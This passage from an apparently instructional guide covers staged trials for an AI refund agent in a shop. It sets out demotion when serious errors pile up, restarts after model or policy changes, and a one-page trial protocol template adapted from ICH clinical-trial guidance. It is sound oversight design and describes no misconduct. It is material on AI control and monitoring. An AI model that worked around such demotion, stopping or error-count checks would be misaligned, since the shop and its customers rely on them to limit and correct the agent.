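
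To demote the agent, the duty manager removes its permission to issue refunds in the payment tool. Requests that the agent has decided but not yet paid go to staff, and the tool checks whether the refund has already been sent so that staff don't pay it twice. In stage 3, the agent also returns to prior review as soon as the shop confirms a 17th serious error from the window, even if that error surfaces in the dispute period. After any demotion, the agent needs a complete new window to move up again.

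The restart rules are mostly the same as for the email agent, so a new model version starts again in shadow. The shop is stricter about smaller changes. Any change to the instructions, the payment tool or the collection of past cases restarts the window at the current stage. If the shop rewrites its returns policy, the agent goes back to prior review for the types of refund affected. A higher limit, such as $100, also starts at prior review, with its own count.

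### A one-page protocol template

ICH, the international body that harmonises rules for drug trials, lists the contents of a trial protocol in its guideline on good clinical practice. Much of that list concerns medicines, but the rest applies to an agent trial and fits on one page.

| Heading | What to write |
|---|---|
| Title and version | Name, number, date and who signed |
| Purpose | The permission the agent may gain and the benefit the organisation expects |
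| Earlier evidence | Results of previous tests, and the versions they tested |
| Context | Model, instructions, tools, stored cases, users and tasks; what is excluded |
| Permission limits | Allowed actions and maximum amounts; which software enforces them |
| Unit | What counts as one case; how to treat repeat users |
| Success metric | One measure, its baseline and the smallest worthwhile gain |
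| Guardrails | Definition of each serious error, its limit and who classifies it |
| Stages | What the agent and people do in each |
| Window | Minimum cases, minimum time and follow-up; the reason for each |
| Analysis | The calculation, the treatment of missing or escalated cases and any early looks |
| Decision | Committee members, their conflicts of interest and whose refusal is final |
| Stopping and demotion | Events that stop the agent at once; who stops it; what happens to unfinished work |
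| Restarts | Changes that reset the count, and the stage to which the agent returns |
| Records | What to log, who can read it and how long to keep it |

ICH recommends building acceptable ranges into a protocol so that small variations don't require an amendment. For instance, the shop could write "reviews within one to three working days" to avoid a formal change whenever a reviewer is ill. The error limit should be a single number, because whoever wants the agent promoted would argue for the looser end of a range.
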